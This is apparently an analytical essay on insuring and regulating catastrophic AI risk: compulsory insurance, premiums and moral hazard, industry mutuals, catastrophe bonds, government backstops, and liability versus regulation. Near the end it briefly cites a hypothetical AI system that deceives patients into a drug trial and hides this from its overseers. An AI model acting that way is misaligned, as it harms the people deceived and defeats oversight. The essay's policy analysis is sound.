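Alongside the November essay, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. No outsider ordered either step. A developer that thought the danger was small would have had no reason to take them, and Anthropic can end both whenever it judges that its safeguards have caught up.

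## How does compulsory insurance change the developer's calculation?

Unlike an approver that wrongly clears a dangerous system, a liability insurer has to pay if there is an accident. In return for a premium, it promises to pay the damages its customer owes, up to a limit called the cover. If insurance is compulsory, nobody may carry on the activity without it, as with driving in nearly every American state.

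### A certain bill in place of an unlikely loss

An insurer that charges exactly what it expects to pay out sets the premium at *p*(*x*)*c*, the accident probability multiplied by the cover *c*. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 who runs a 1% risk of doing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person's expected loss is only $1,000. With $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000. If the insurer can see how much care its customer takes, cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves $500 on the premium, whereas it would reduce an uninsured person's expected loss by only $100.

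Shavell was concerned with people who can't pay for the harm they do, but a premium also affects people who misjudge the risk. The developer with θ = 0.1 puts the chance of disaster from an unprotected release at 0.1%. If the insurer correctly puts it at 1%, each $1 billion of cover costs $10 million. The developer may think $9 million of this is wasted, but it owes the money whether or not anything goes wrong.

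In the AXRP interview, Weil uses compulsory insurance to bring in a more cautious decision-maker. A company whose leaders dismiss catastrophic risk would have to convince an insurer to cover it, and the insurer loses money if it pays out more than it collects. Weil would have a regulator estimate the worst harm a system could do and require that much cover, leaving the insurer to estimate how likely that harm is. The developer could then deploy the system if it found a policy it could afford.

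An insurer has more reason than an ordinary auditor to estimate the risk accurately. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that an insurer that charges too little will lose money on claims, while one that charges too much will lose the customer. The insurer's money stays at risk while the policy runs, so it has a reason to keep monitoring the developer. It would reconsider the price if the developer began a large new training run or decided to publish a model's weights. Insurers also charge more for risks they can't evaluate, which would give even a complacent developer a financial reason to make its systems easier to examine.

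Competition among insurers can still produce a premium that is too low. If five insurers estimate the risk with independent errors like those of the five developers in the earlier example, a developer that takes the cheapest quote will typically pay 31% of the correct premium. To avoid losing money on the customers it wins, each insurer would have to charge roughly three times its own best estimate. Trout thinks experienced insurers have learned to do something like this, since they add more to the price when a risk is uncertain.

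### Why an optimist won't buy enough

The developer with θ = 0.1 thinks $1 billion of cover is worth $1 million. At a correct price of $10 million, it would buy none unless it was very risk-averse.

Limited assets make insurance even less attractive. *The judgment proof problem* (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover. 70% of the premium pays for damages that this person would never have had to pay. If a developer also underestimates the risk, the two effects multiply. Full cover for the unprotected system in the running example should cost $5 billion, but a developer with $50 billion of assets and θ = 0.1 would value it at $50 million, or 1% of the price.

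A voluntary insurance market would tend to miss the developers who most underestimate their risk. Trout cites evidence that overconfident consumers buy less insurance than anxious ones, although nobody has established whether firms behave the same way. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends making insurance compulsory for certain uses of AI.

Compulsory insurance can also prevent activities that are worth more than their expected harm. Shavell points out that people may be unable to pay the premium, especially if the income from the activity comes later. This could happen to an AI startup that earns nothing until it releases its system. It may therefore be best to require less than full cover.

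### How much cover it takes

Suppose the developer is strictly liable and can pay whatever damages exceed its cover. The premium is correct and falls as care rises. The developer minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*c* + θ*p*(*x*)(*h* − *c*).

The second term is the premium, which the developer counts in full. The third is the damages it expects to pay itself, and it still underestimates those. If *k* is the insured share of the harm, *c*/*h*, the sum becomes

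*x* + [θ + (1 − θ)*k*]*p*(*x*)*h*.

Insurance therefore has the same effect as raising the belief ratio from θ to θ + (1 − θ)*k*. With full cover (*k* = 1), the ratio is 1 and the developer's estimate no longer matters. With partial cover, the developer still leaves a share (1 − θ)(1 − *k*) of the true expected harm out of its calculation.

Take θ = 0.1 and $20 billion of cover, which is 4% of the $500 billion of damage. The ratio rises only to 0.136. The developer thinks an unprotected release would cost it

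0.136 × $5 billion = $0.68 billion,

made up of a $0.2 billion premium and $0.48 billion of expected damages. The first dollar of care would save it only 68 cents, so it takes no care. It deploys the $2 billion system, and the net loss is $3 billion, the same as without insurance.

The developer starts to take care when the first dollar saves more than a dollar:

5(0.1 + 0.9*k*) > 1.

This requires *k* to exceed one-ninth, or about $56 billion of cover. Above that level, it spends ln[5(0.1 + 0.9*k*)] billion dollars on care and sees a further $1 billion in premium and expected damages. It stops deploying the $2 billion system when this total exceeds $2 billion:

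ln[5(0.1 + 0.9*k*)] + 1 > 2.

That happens when *k* exceeds 49.3%, or about $246 billion of cover.

| Cover | Premium if it deploys | Care if it deploys | Total cost it expects | Net result, $2 billion system | Net result, $4 billion system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0.50 billion | −$3 billion | −$1 billion |
| $20 billion | $0.20 billion | $0 | $0.68 billion | −$3 billion | −$1 billion |
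| $100 billion | $0.71 billion | $0.34 billion | $1.34 billion | −$1.91 billion | $0.09 billion |
| $200 billion | $0.87 billion | $0.83 billion | $1.83 billion | −$1.01 billion | $0.99 billion |
| $300 billion | $0.94 billion | $1.16 billion | $2.16 billion | $0 (not deployed) | $1.27 billion |
| $500 billion | $1 billion | $1.61 billion | $2.61 billion | $0 (not deployed) | $1.39 billion |

A developer with only $50 billion of its own to lose would have to carry more insurance, about $95 billion before it took any care and $267 billion before it withheld the $2 billion system. Both figures are far more than private insurers are likely to provide. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain the private market, and that anything much larger would exceed its capacity.

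For a developer that can pay, the effect of compulsory insurance depends on the share of the harm it covers. If the disaster did $50 billion of damage and had a 10% chance of happening without precautions, the expected harm would be the same, but the two thresholds would fall to about $5.6 billion and $25 billion. Compulsory insurance can therefore be much more effective against moderately large disasters than against the very largest.

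Under negligence, an insurer owes nothing if its customer has met the court's standard of care, so it can charge a careful developer almost nothing. Full cover would lead the developer with θ = 0.1 to meet the standard, which it wouldn't do without insurance. But because its premium wouldn't include the harm that remains despite this care, the developer would then deploy the $2 billion system, at a net loss of $0.61 billion.

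### When the premium ignores care

So far, the insurer has been able to see the developer's precautions. If it can't, it has to charge a fixed premium *P*, and the developer minimises

*x* + *P* + θ*p*(*x*)(*h* − *c*).

Once insured, the developer has no financial reason to prevent the harm its policy covers. This is moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. With full cover, even a developer that knew the true risk would spend nothing on precautions. An insurer that expected this would charge $5 billion, and at that price neither system in the example would be worth deploying.

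The next table shows the net result of releasing the $4 billion system with $250 billion of cover. In the last column, the insurer can't observe the developer's care but correctly guesses how much care it will take, and sets the fixed premium to match.

| Belief ratio θ | No insurance | Premium falls with care | Premium ignores care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.39 billion | $1.39 billion | $1.08 billion |
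| 0.5 | $1.08 billion | $1.34 billion | −$0.22 billion |
| 0.1 | −$1 billion | $1.17 billion | −$1 billion |

A fixed premium, which doesn't depend on care, makes the most difference when the developer is only mildly optimistic. Without insurance, a developer with θ = 0.5 spends $0.92 billion on care. With a fixed premium, it spends only $0.22 billion, which is enough of a drop to make a worthwhile release harmful. The developer with θ = 0.1 does no worse, because it took no care even without insurance. Trout cites an experiment by Jantsje Mol and colleagues in which moral hazard was weaker for very unlikely losses, possibly because people were already ignoring those losses.

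Even a fixed premium does some good, because the developer must pay it to deploy. With $250 billion of cover, it keeps the $2 billion system off the market at all three belief ratios. Trout likewise argues that insurers unable to judge a company's precautions could still base the premium on the scale of its operations and the sectors that use its products. This would discourage excessive activity even if it did little to make the company more careful.

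Insurers usually reduce moral hazard by leaving part of the loss with the customer, and Weil wants AI policies to do this. But an optimistic developer underestimates its own share of the loss. A developer with θ = 0.1 that had to pay the first $50 billion of damage itself would take no more care than an accurate one that had to pay the first $5 billion. Conditions on the policy would work better. An insurer could refuse cover unless the developer installed particular safeguards, and the developer would have to comply whatever it believed about the risk.

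Requiring developers to hold enough assets to pay damages has the same problem. Shavell finds that this can work better than compulsory insurance when insurers can't observe care, because the injurer's own money stays at stake. But Shavell assumes that injurers know the true probabilities. A developer with θ = 0.1 would discount the loss of its own $500 billion just as heavily. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash.

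### When insurers do more good than harm

In Trout's general account, insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard only if firms' incentives are flawed to begin with. If firms already took the right amount of care, insurance could only make them take less. The insurer must also be able to correct the flawed incentives and have a reason to make the effort.

Trout finds that developers' incentives need the most correction for large accidents that hurt outsiders. Customers put little pressure on developers to prevent these accidents, and the research needed is expensive and easy for rivals to copy. An insurer that covered all the leading developers would benefit from the research whichever of them used it. A disaster caused by one careless developer would also damage the whole industry's reputation, as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. A company that expects the government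 to rescue it after a disaster has less to fear from one, but an insurance premium makes it pay for the risk in advance.

Trout was surprised to conclude that competition and founders' optimism are bigger problems than developers' inability to pay damages. An extra $20 billion of liability, which Trout thinks is about the most commercial insurers could cover, would be unlikely to bankrupt Alphabet or Microsoft, although it could bankrupt some startups. The insurer's independence from the developer's beliefs is therefore more important than the extra money the insurer provides.

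Trout expects insurers to be less prone to optimism, partly because regulators make them prepare for rare events. European rules, for example, require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5% confidence. But that test also has a threshold, so an insurer whose only risk was a disaster with a 0.2% chance of happening within the year could pass without setting aside anything for it. In the running example, the best precautions leave exactly a 0.2% chance of disaster.

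The insurer also needs a reason to study the risk carefully. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million. When losses are small and frequent, an insurer can correct its prices as claims come in. It can't do this with a catastrophe that might bankrupt it, so it has to study the risk in advance.

An insurer can also save money by helping its customers avoid liability, such as by hiring lawyers who keep damaging evidence out of court. Trout therefore favours clear and strict liability, which leaves less to argue about in court. Under negligence, a single insurer covering the whole industry might prefer low safety standards, because courts tend to judge a company's care by what its competitors do.

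Deliberate misuse is harder for insurers to control. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* accepts that they will always struggle to price or prevent criminal uses of AI, as they do with cybercrime. This is a serious gap, since one of the main catastrophes people fear is a terrorist using AI to make a pathogen. The insurer could still require safeguards that made the system harder to misuse.

### A shallow mandate and a deep one

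Trout compares two ways of writing the law. In the worse version, many developers and the businesses that use their systems must carry about $100 million of insurance against a wide range of harms, but insurers may exclude risks they don't want to cover. Trout expects several insurers to compete by charging low premiums and waiting to see what claims arrive. They would almost certainly exclude biological weapons and the failure of critical infrastructure, so the law would do little about the risks that developers neglect most.

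Trout's preferred version applies only to the few developers at the frontier and to catastrophes named in the law. These developers would have to buy at least $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a high rating for financial strength, and the policy could not exclude the usual catastrophic risks. Insurers would probably not offer this willingly, so Trout would have the government encourage developers to form their own insurer. If the developers didn't, the government would threaten to make existing insurers provide the cover jointly.

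Even this deeper cover would barely change the premium calculation. In the running example, the correct premium for $2 billion of cover on an unprotected system is $20 million. The developer with θ = 0.1 would expect a total cost of $0.52 billion and still take no care. The policy might also pay for smaller accidents that the same precautions would prevent, but the chance of a full $2 billion claim would have to be about 25% before the premium led the developer to take any care.

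Most of the benefit would therefore have to come from the insurer's conditions, its research and its power to refuse cover. A refusal would stop a developer as surely as a regulator's would. But the insurer risks only $2 billion of the $500 billion, so it has only a weak reason to insist on expensive precautions. Weil concedes that extreme risks would hardly affect the premium, because an insurer facing a loss larger than its assets is itself judgment-proof, but argues that stronger containment and closer monitoring would reduce both the accidents that insurers can cover and the catastrophes that they can't. Weil would also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones and keep public oversight of the extreme risks.

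### Who should own the insurer?

The largest technology companies could satisfy an ordinary mandate through a captive, an insurance company that a firm owns and uses to insure itself. Trout would not allow this, since a captive would do nothing to correct the parent's optimism. The premium moves from one part of the group to another, and the group still bears the whole loss. Whatever the captive charges, the group's expected cost by its own estimate is

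*x* + θ*p*(*x*)*h*,

the same as with no insurance at all. Captives would also take the largest customers out of the market, which could leave smaller developers unable to find cover.

Trout's first choice is a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. Its members share the losses, so each has a reason to check that the others are careful. They also know the technology and could lend the mutual their engineers. Because a single mutual would insure every frontier developer, a developer couldn't shop around for the most optimistic insurer.

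A mutual is well suited to developers who are each optimistic only about themselves. Suppose all five members accept that a typical release has a 1% chance of disaster, but each believes its own has only a 0.1% chance. Each would want strict rules and accurate premiums for the other four, and could be outvoted when it asked for an exception. But if all five thought the risk was 0.1% for everyone, they would vote for low premiums and weak conditions. Mutuals also return surplus money to their members, so a developer that expected no claims might regard much of its premium as a refundable deposit.

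Trout hopes that requiring a high financial rating would help the mutual resist pressure to charge too little. Trout ranks the fallback, a joint association of existing insurers, second because it would charge more and probably invest less in preventing accidents. But its owners would be outsiders with their own money at stake, which could matter more than the mutual's expertise if AI developers as a group underestimate the risk.

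## Can insurers price and pay for catastrophic AI harm?

An outside insurer can correct a developer's optimism only if it estimates the risk better than the developer does and has enough money to pay the claims. Governments have relied on insurers to restrain other dangerous industries, but most of the evidence on whether this works concerns accidents far smaller and more common than an AI catastrophe.

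### Oil wells and fuel tanks

In 2001, Texas passed a law that made oil and gas producers buy private insurance for damage beyond what they could pay themselves. Until then, a small driller could escape a large bill by going bankrupt. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, insurers based each driller's premium on its safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

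*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) measured the effects using the state's administrative records. Small firms produced less, and their environmental results improved substantially. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production, which may have done more harm than good, stopped.

The insurance requirement therefore seems to have improved both the care drillers took and the amount of drilling. But it could have done this even if every driller had estimated its risks perfectly, because bankruptcy had allowed small firms to ignore damage they knew they might cause. The Texas results are good evidence that insurance helps with judgment-proof firms, but not that it helps with firms that underestimate their risks.

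Underground fuel tanks at petrol stations provide a closer test. The tanks can leak into water supplies, and many American states run funds that pay for the cleanup. Private insurers usually charge more for a riskier tank, while state funds rarely do. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) followed individual sites over 14 years and studied what happened when a state closed its fund and left owners to buy private cover.

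The switch to private insurance reduced leaks by more than 20%. In Michigan, that meant over 3,000 fewer leaks in eight years. At an average cleanup cost of $125,000, this saved about $400 million, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?* Private insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace leak-prone tanks before they failed.

This study compares insurance priced by risk with insurance that mostly ignores it, so it supports the earlier calculation, in which a premium worked much better if taking more care lowered it. Under risk-based pricing, an owner who felt sure that an old tank would hold still had to pay more to insure it. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) adds that insurance can work here when other policies don't, because small firms escape fines through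 bankruptcy and ignore risk management rules.

However, fuel leaks are common. The Environmental Protection Agency estimates that 6,300 new ones occur in the United States each year, so an insurer that expected half the true number would soon discover its mistake from its claims.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear accidents are rare, so nuclear insurance resembles the AI problem more closely. In the 1950s, private insurers would not cover commercial reactors at a price that electricity companies could afford. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has since extended to 2065.

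The Act divides the cost of an accident into three layers. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government backs both. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* credits this system with giving insurers the confidence to enter the market while keeping the industry accountable. Its lead author, Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, and several co-authors work for insurers or brokers.

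A nuclear operator that underestimates the risk of an accident still has to pay premiums to private insurers in advance. The industry's $13 billion layer would influence it less, because that money comes from charges that operators owe only after an accident. The charges come to about $130 million for each of roughly a hundred reactors. An operator that thinks accidents are a tenth as likely as they really are will count only a tenth of the expected charge, just as it would under liability.

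The government also charged operators for its protection. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, reports that the government calculated these fees by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate. Operators therefore could not lower their fees by running their plants more safely.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that the system has produced modest net revenue for the government. That doesn't show that the fees were high enough, because an insurer that charges far too little for a rare disaster also makes money until the disaster happens. It is also hard to separate the effect of insurance on safety from that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which supervises every plant.

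### The case against relying on insurers

In 2022, law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz made the case against regulation by insurance. As Trout summarises their examples, insurers have failed to control moral hazard or to coordinate with one another. They have charged too little in order to win customers, and have even encouraged companies to hide information or treat safety as a box-ticking exercise.

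Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff applied this criticism to AI in 2025, using the history of cyber insurance. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes their findings. Cyber insurers competed by offering lower prices and broader cover, but they set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed customers' ransom payments, which arguably helped finance more attacks.

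Allen replies that insurers never had the tools to inspect their customers' security and never pooled data on attacks, so the remedy is to develop such tools and pool data for AI. Allen's report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies recommends licensed private verifiers, an idea developed by Fathom, the nonprofit that paid for the research. Schwarcz and Wolff also want better data, but would have regulators require companies to report incidents in a standard form.

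Cyberattacks are frequent, so insurers had a steady flow of claims to learn from, yet they still demanded little of policyholders. This is worrying because they would have no such claims for AI catastrophes. However, insurers may study a risk more carefully when a single claim could ruin them, as Trout argues, and most cyber claims are much smaller than that.

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that worries about insuring AI will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted", because cyber insurance also began with tiny policies and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. But an insurance market can thrive without making its customers safer, so Abraham can expect insurers to sell plenty of AI cover and still doubt that they will regulate AI well.

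### What underwriters lack

To judge whether they can cover a risk, insurers often use criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. In October 2025, the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied nine of these criteria to generative AI and concluded that it failed three outright.

Insurers lack useful loss data for pricing catastrophic AI harm. Allen lists AI-related losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false information, to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. Neither case helps an underwriter estimate the chance that a model will help somebody make a pathogen.

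Data on AI also go out of date quickly. Claims can take a year or more to affect an insurer's prices. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. The report suggests that insurers use tests of current systems instead of waiting for claims. But insurers may not have access to the most dangerous models. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re said in June that restricted releases such as Mythos had left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

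Insurers also need losses to be largely independent of one another. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 businesses $10 million of cover each, and each business has a 1% chance of claiming the full amount this year. Expected claims are $100 million. If the claims are independent, there is more than a 99.5% chance that at most 19 businesses will claim, so $190 million is enough to pass the European solvency test described earlier.

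Now suppose all 1,000 businesses use the same AI model, and a fault in it would harm them all at once. Expected claims are still $100 million, but there is a 1% chance that the insurer will owe $10 billion. The insurer would need about 53 times as much money to pass the same test. This scenario is realistic because three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments.

Finally, insurers need to limit how much they can lose. They can do this by capping the policy's payout, but then they have little reason to estimate how likely losses above the cap are, and the premium doesn't reflect those losses.

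### When the cheapest insurer is the most optimistic

Insurers may underestimate AI risks too. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous AI agents. The surveys used different questions and concern businesses that use AI rather than frontier developers, but they give little reason to assume that insurers are sceptical about how well AI risk is managed.

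Insurers have also been covering AI without charging for it. A policy that doesn't mention AI may still pay for harm an AI system causes, which the industry calls silent cover. Allen reports an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from silent cover. Leaving AI out of the premium has the same effect as estimating that it adds no risk.

Insurers made a similar mistake with terrorism before September 2001. After the attacks, they rushed to exclude it from their policies. Major construction projects halted because lenders required terrorism cover that borrowers could no longer buy. Before the 2008 financial crisis, insurers guaranteed complex mortgage investments whose risks they couldn't properly assess. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* notes that some of these insurers later needed bailouts.

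Competition can make such mistakes worse. As the previous section showed, a developer that takes the cheapest of five honest quotes typically pays 31% of the correct premium. For a rare disaster, years of experience may not correct the error. Suppose the yearly risk is 1% and an accurate insurer charges $10 million for $1 billion of cover, while a rival charges $1 million. The rival has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, and by then it may have taken all the customers.

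A law that requires insurance but lets developers choose their insurer could therefore replace the developer's estimate with that of the most optimistic insurer. Whether this helps depends on how far the developer underestimates the risk. Suppose full cover is available at 31% of the correct price, and the premium falls with care. A developer with a belief ratio of 0.1 would release the $2 billion system at a net loss of $1.65 billion, compared with $3 billion under strict liability alone. But a developer with a belief ratio of 0.5 would lose only $0.92 billion without insurance, so the underpriced policy would make its decision worse.

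### The market in 2026

Many insurers are now trying to stop covering AI. Allen reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the applicants, and state regulators approved over 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Insurers may not use the exclusions that regulators approve. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to use it.

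Some of the exclusions are very broad. One from W. R. Berkley removes cover for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an insurer could refuse to pay if a plaintiff merely alleged that AI was involved. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so Marsh has an interest in keeping it available.

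A small specialist market for AI insurance has appeared. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, making 1,430 combinations. Insurers had taken a visible position on only 461. They expressly offered cover in 52.7% of those and excluded it in 19.7%. In the other 27.5%, cover was silent or unclear.

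These figures come mainly from insurers' public statements rather than their contracts, so Leung and colleagues treat the 52.7% as an upper limit. Many of the threats are also ordinary business risks, and several insurers advertise cover for false statements by chatbots, copyright infringement and models that become less accurate over time. None of the products covers the combined losses across many insured businesses when one widely used model fails. Leung and colleagues identify such losses as the one new insurability problem in their survey.

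The available cover also doesn't match the incidents that have happened. Seven products cover declining model accuracy, but a companion study of 3,054 public incidents found none from that cause. Deepfake fraud was the most common recent problem, and only three products cover it.

Specialist AI policies generally pay at most $25 million to $50 million. The largest developers can get more, but not enough for a catastrophe. OpenAI reportedly had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025. In the running example, a developer with θ = 0.1 needed about $56 billion of cover before the premium led it to take any care, and OpenAI's cover is about 0.5% of that. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. This might help to pay victims, but the developer would still be the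 one estimating the risk.

Anthropic acknowledged in its October filing to go public that a catastrophe could exceed what insurance could cover. If the law still required full coverage, no developer could buy it, and the requirement would amount to a ban. Insurers would then block systems for lack of capital, whether or not they thought the systems were too dangerous.

### Four ways to find the money or the price

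The main proposals would bring in other sources of money or use insurers' estimates without relying on their capital.

| Proposal | Whose estimate sets the price? | Who pays after a disaster? |
|---|---|---|
| Industry mutual | The mutual's managers, who answer to the developers | The developers, with help from outside insurers |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors, advised by risk modellers | Investors, up to the value of the bond |
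| Government insurance | Surveyed experts in Trout's version, or nobody if cover is free | Taxpayers |
| Compulsory scenario pricing | Insurers' underwriters | Nobody, unless the insurers must also sell cover |

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, because ordinary insurers probably couldn't provide most of the money. The model is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which nuclear companies own. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, also proposes a mutual, which would enforce standards, review incidents and fund shared safety research. Dattani and both co-authors work for AIUC.

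A mutual insurer formed by AI developers could also struggle to pay claims after a catastrophe. Investors might abandon the whole industry, and the members would then lose much of their value just when the mutual needed their money. Having members pay in advance would be safer and would influence optimistic developers more than a promise to pay after a disaster.

**Catastrophe bonds.** An investor in a catastrophe bond puts money into a trust and receives interest. If a specified disaster happens, the trust uses some or all of the money to pay claims. Otherwise, the investor gets it back. Catastrophe bonds could draw on far more money than insurers have, and because the money is already in the trust, it can pay claims even if the investor has since run out of money.

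But full funding makes the cover expensive. In the running example, releasing the $4 billion system with the best precautions produces a gain of $1.39 billion. If a bond covered the full $500 billion for a year and investors wanted an extra return of 1% on top of their expected losses, the developer would pay an extra $5 billion. An extra return above about 0.28% would exceed the gain and stop this useful release. The extra charge would also be the same no matter how careful the developer was, so it would work like a flat tax.

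The price of a small bond issue would mostly reflect the views of the investors who think disaster least likely, because they will accept the lowest return and so would buy first. A larger issue would also have to attract more sceptical investors, so its price would better reflect what investors collectively know about the danger, as some researchers hope bond prices would. But even that price would leave out the risk of extinction, because investors would be no better off in an extinction if they held government bonds instead.

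*Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that outside investors know much less than the developers, so somebody would still have to assess the risk for them. Leung and colleagues point out that nobody has agreed on an event that should trigger payment. For example, a model outage is easy to detect but may have little to do with the harm victims suffer.

**Government as the last-resort insurer.** Allen recommends preparing a government scheme for AI losses too large for private insurers, with layers of cover like those for nuclear power. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which Allen cites, sketches a version in which private insurance pays about the first $500 million and an industry pool pays the next tens of billions. The law would have to define an AI catastrophe carefully to avoid disputes like the one that followed the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, when the drug company Merck and its insurers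 spent years fighting over whether a war exclusion applied to a $1.4 billion claim.

If the government layer were free, it could weaken deterrence, because developers would ignore the damage it covered, just as judgment-proof firms ignore damages they can't pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites evidence that the American terrorism insurance scheme, which it calls a straight subsidy, has created moral hazard.

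In 2024, before joining AIUC, Trout proposed charging developers for government protection. Every developer training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would pay a fee. A government agency would estimate the damage from various disasters, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the probability of each in a regular survey.

The survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays people more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. The main part of the reward is

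log(actual share giving the answer ÷ predicted share).

Suppose respondents predict that 20% of them will put the risk above 1%, but 40% do. With natural logarithms, those who put it above 1% score log(0.4/0.2), or 0.69, while everyone else scores log(0.6/0.8), or −0.29. If most people answer honestly, each person can expect to earn the most by doing the same. Developers would still want to lower their own fees, so Trout suggests leaving out a developer's answer when calculating its fee and making sure that most respondents are independent.

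The method rewards experts for answering honestly, but their answers can still be wrong. If they share the industry's optimism, the fee will be too low. Trout would also base the fee on computing power, which could repeat the flaw in the nuclear fees. The fee would give a developer a reason to improve its safeguards only if the survey covered them and better safeguards lowered the fee.

The great advantage of a government fee is that the government can charge for $500 billion of protection without setting that sum aside, since it can tax or borrow later. A private insurer needs capital to back its promises. A promise to pay for extinction would be meaningless, but the fee could still deter risk-taking. Trout acknowledges that the scheme can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax.

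**Compulsory scenario pricing.** Governments could also make insurers quote prices for covering particular AI disasters. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests adding AI catastrophes to the work of the federal terrorism insurance programme. In the programme's 2024 exercise, described earlier, insurers estimated the damage from a given attack but not its probability. If they also had to quote a price for covering the attack, they would have to estimate its probability. Ignoring costs and profit, a quote of $2 million for $1 billion of cover implies a 0.2% chance of a full claim. Insurers could price the kind of detailed scenarios that Carpenter and colleagues propose.

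An insurer that only had to name a price would lose nothing by getting it wrong. The government could therefore require each insurer to sell a small amount of cover, say $50 million, at the price it quoted. The government could then apply the median rate to the whole $500 billion and collect the result as a tax. At a rate of 0.2%, the tax would be $1 billion, which is correct for the well-guarded system in the running example. Insurers would probably add a margin for uncertainty, which would make the tax too high. They might also decide that a 0.2% chance of losing $50 million, an expected loss of $100,000, didn't justify months of research.

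## Whose estimate should count when nobody knows the true risk?

A risk tax, an approval rule and compulsory insurance all replace the developer's estimate with someone else's. This helps only if the other estimate is more accurate, and there are serious reasons to think it won't be. The people who built a system know how it behaved in testing and which safeguards failed, while an official learns this second-hand.

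### The case for leaving the estimate to the developer

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) gives four considerations for choosing between the two: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether injurers can pay for the harm they do, whether victims will sue them, and what each system costs to run. The article, published in a journal in 1984, became the standard argument for liability where firms know more than regulators.

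In Shavell's (1983) *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, each party knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only how harm varies across the group, so it has to set one standard of care for everyone. Safe parties then take too much care and dangerous ones too little. Under liability, each party adjusts its care to the harm it could do, but it takes too little if it can't pay for that harm or might escape a lawsuit.

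In Shavell's example, an accident would do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the party, and the best single standard is to spend $86.12 on care. Liability works better than this standard if parties each have $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued, but worse if they each have $60,000 and a 50% chance.

Weil prefers liability on similar grounds, arguing that most AI expertise is in the laboratories. In the AXRP interview, Weil allowed that Filan might know better than OpenAI's staff, but added, "I don't think Congress knows better." Weil also points out that a regulator writing safety rules has to know what to do about the risk as well as how large it is.

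The timing of the estimate also matters. Weil imagines an AI system that deceives patients into joining a drug trial, hides this from its overseers and is found out when the drug harms the patients. A jury setting near-miss damages would know how the system had failed, but a regulator deciding before release could not. The jury has this advantage only if a small failure comes first. Weil still favours liability, and Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) advertised a talk in which Weil would defend it as the "central pillar" of AI governance, alongside compulsory insurance.

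A Cato Institute article gives another reason to be sceptical of regulators, which is that nobody pays them for being right. But it also notes that courts learn only what the parties choose to present, so a jury may not be much better informed. Doubts about Congress don't apply to every outsider, because an insurer has its own money at stake, and the METR staff working inside Anthropic see much of what the company's own risk team sees.

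### Knowing more and judging worse

Knowing more about a system does not guarantee a more accurate estimate of its danger. An engineer may know which tests a model failed and still be too confident that the failures don't matter. A developer may know which of its systems are the most dangerous and still underestimate the danger of all of them.

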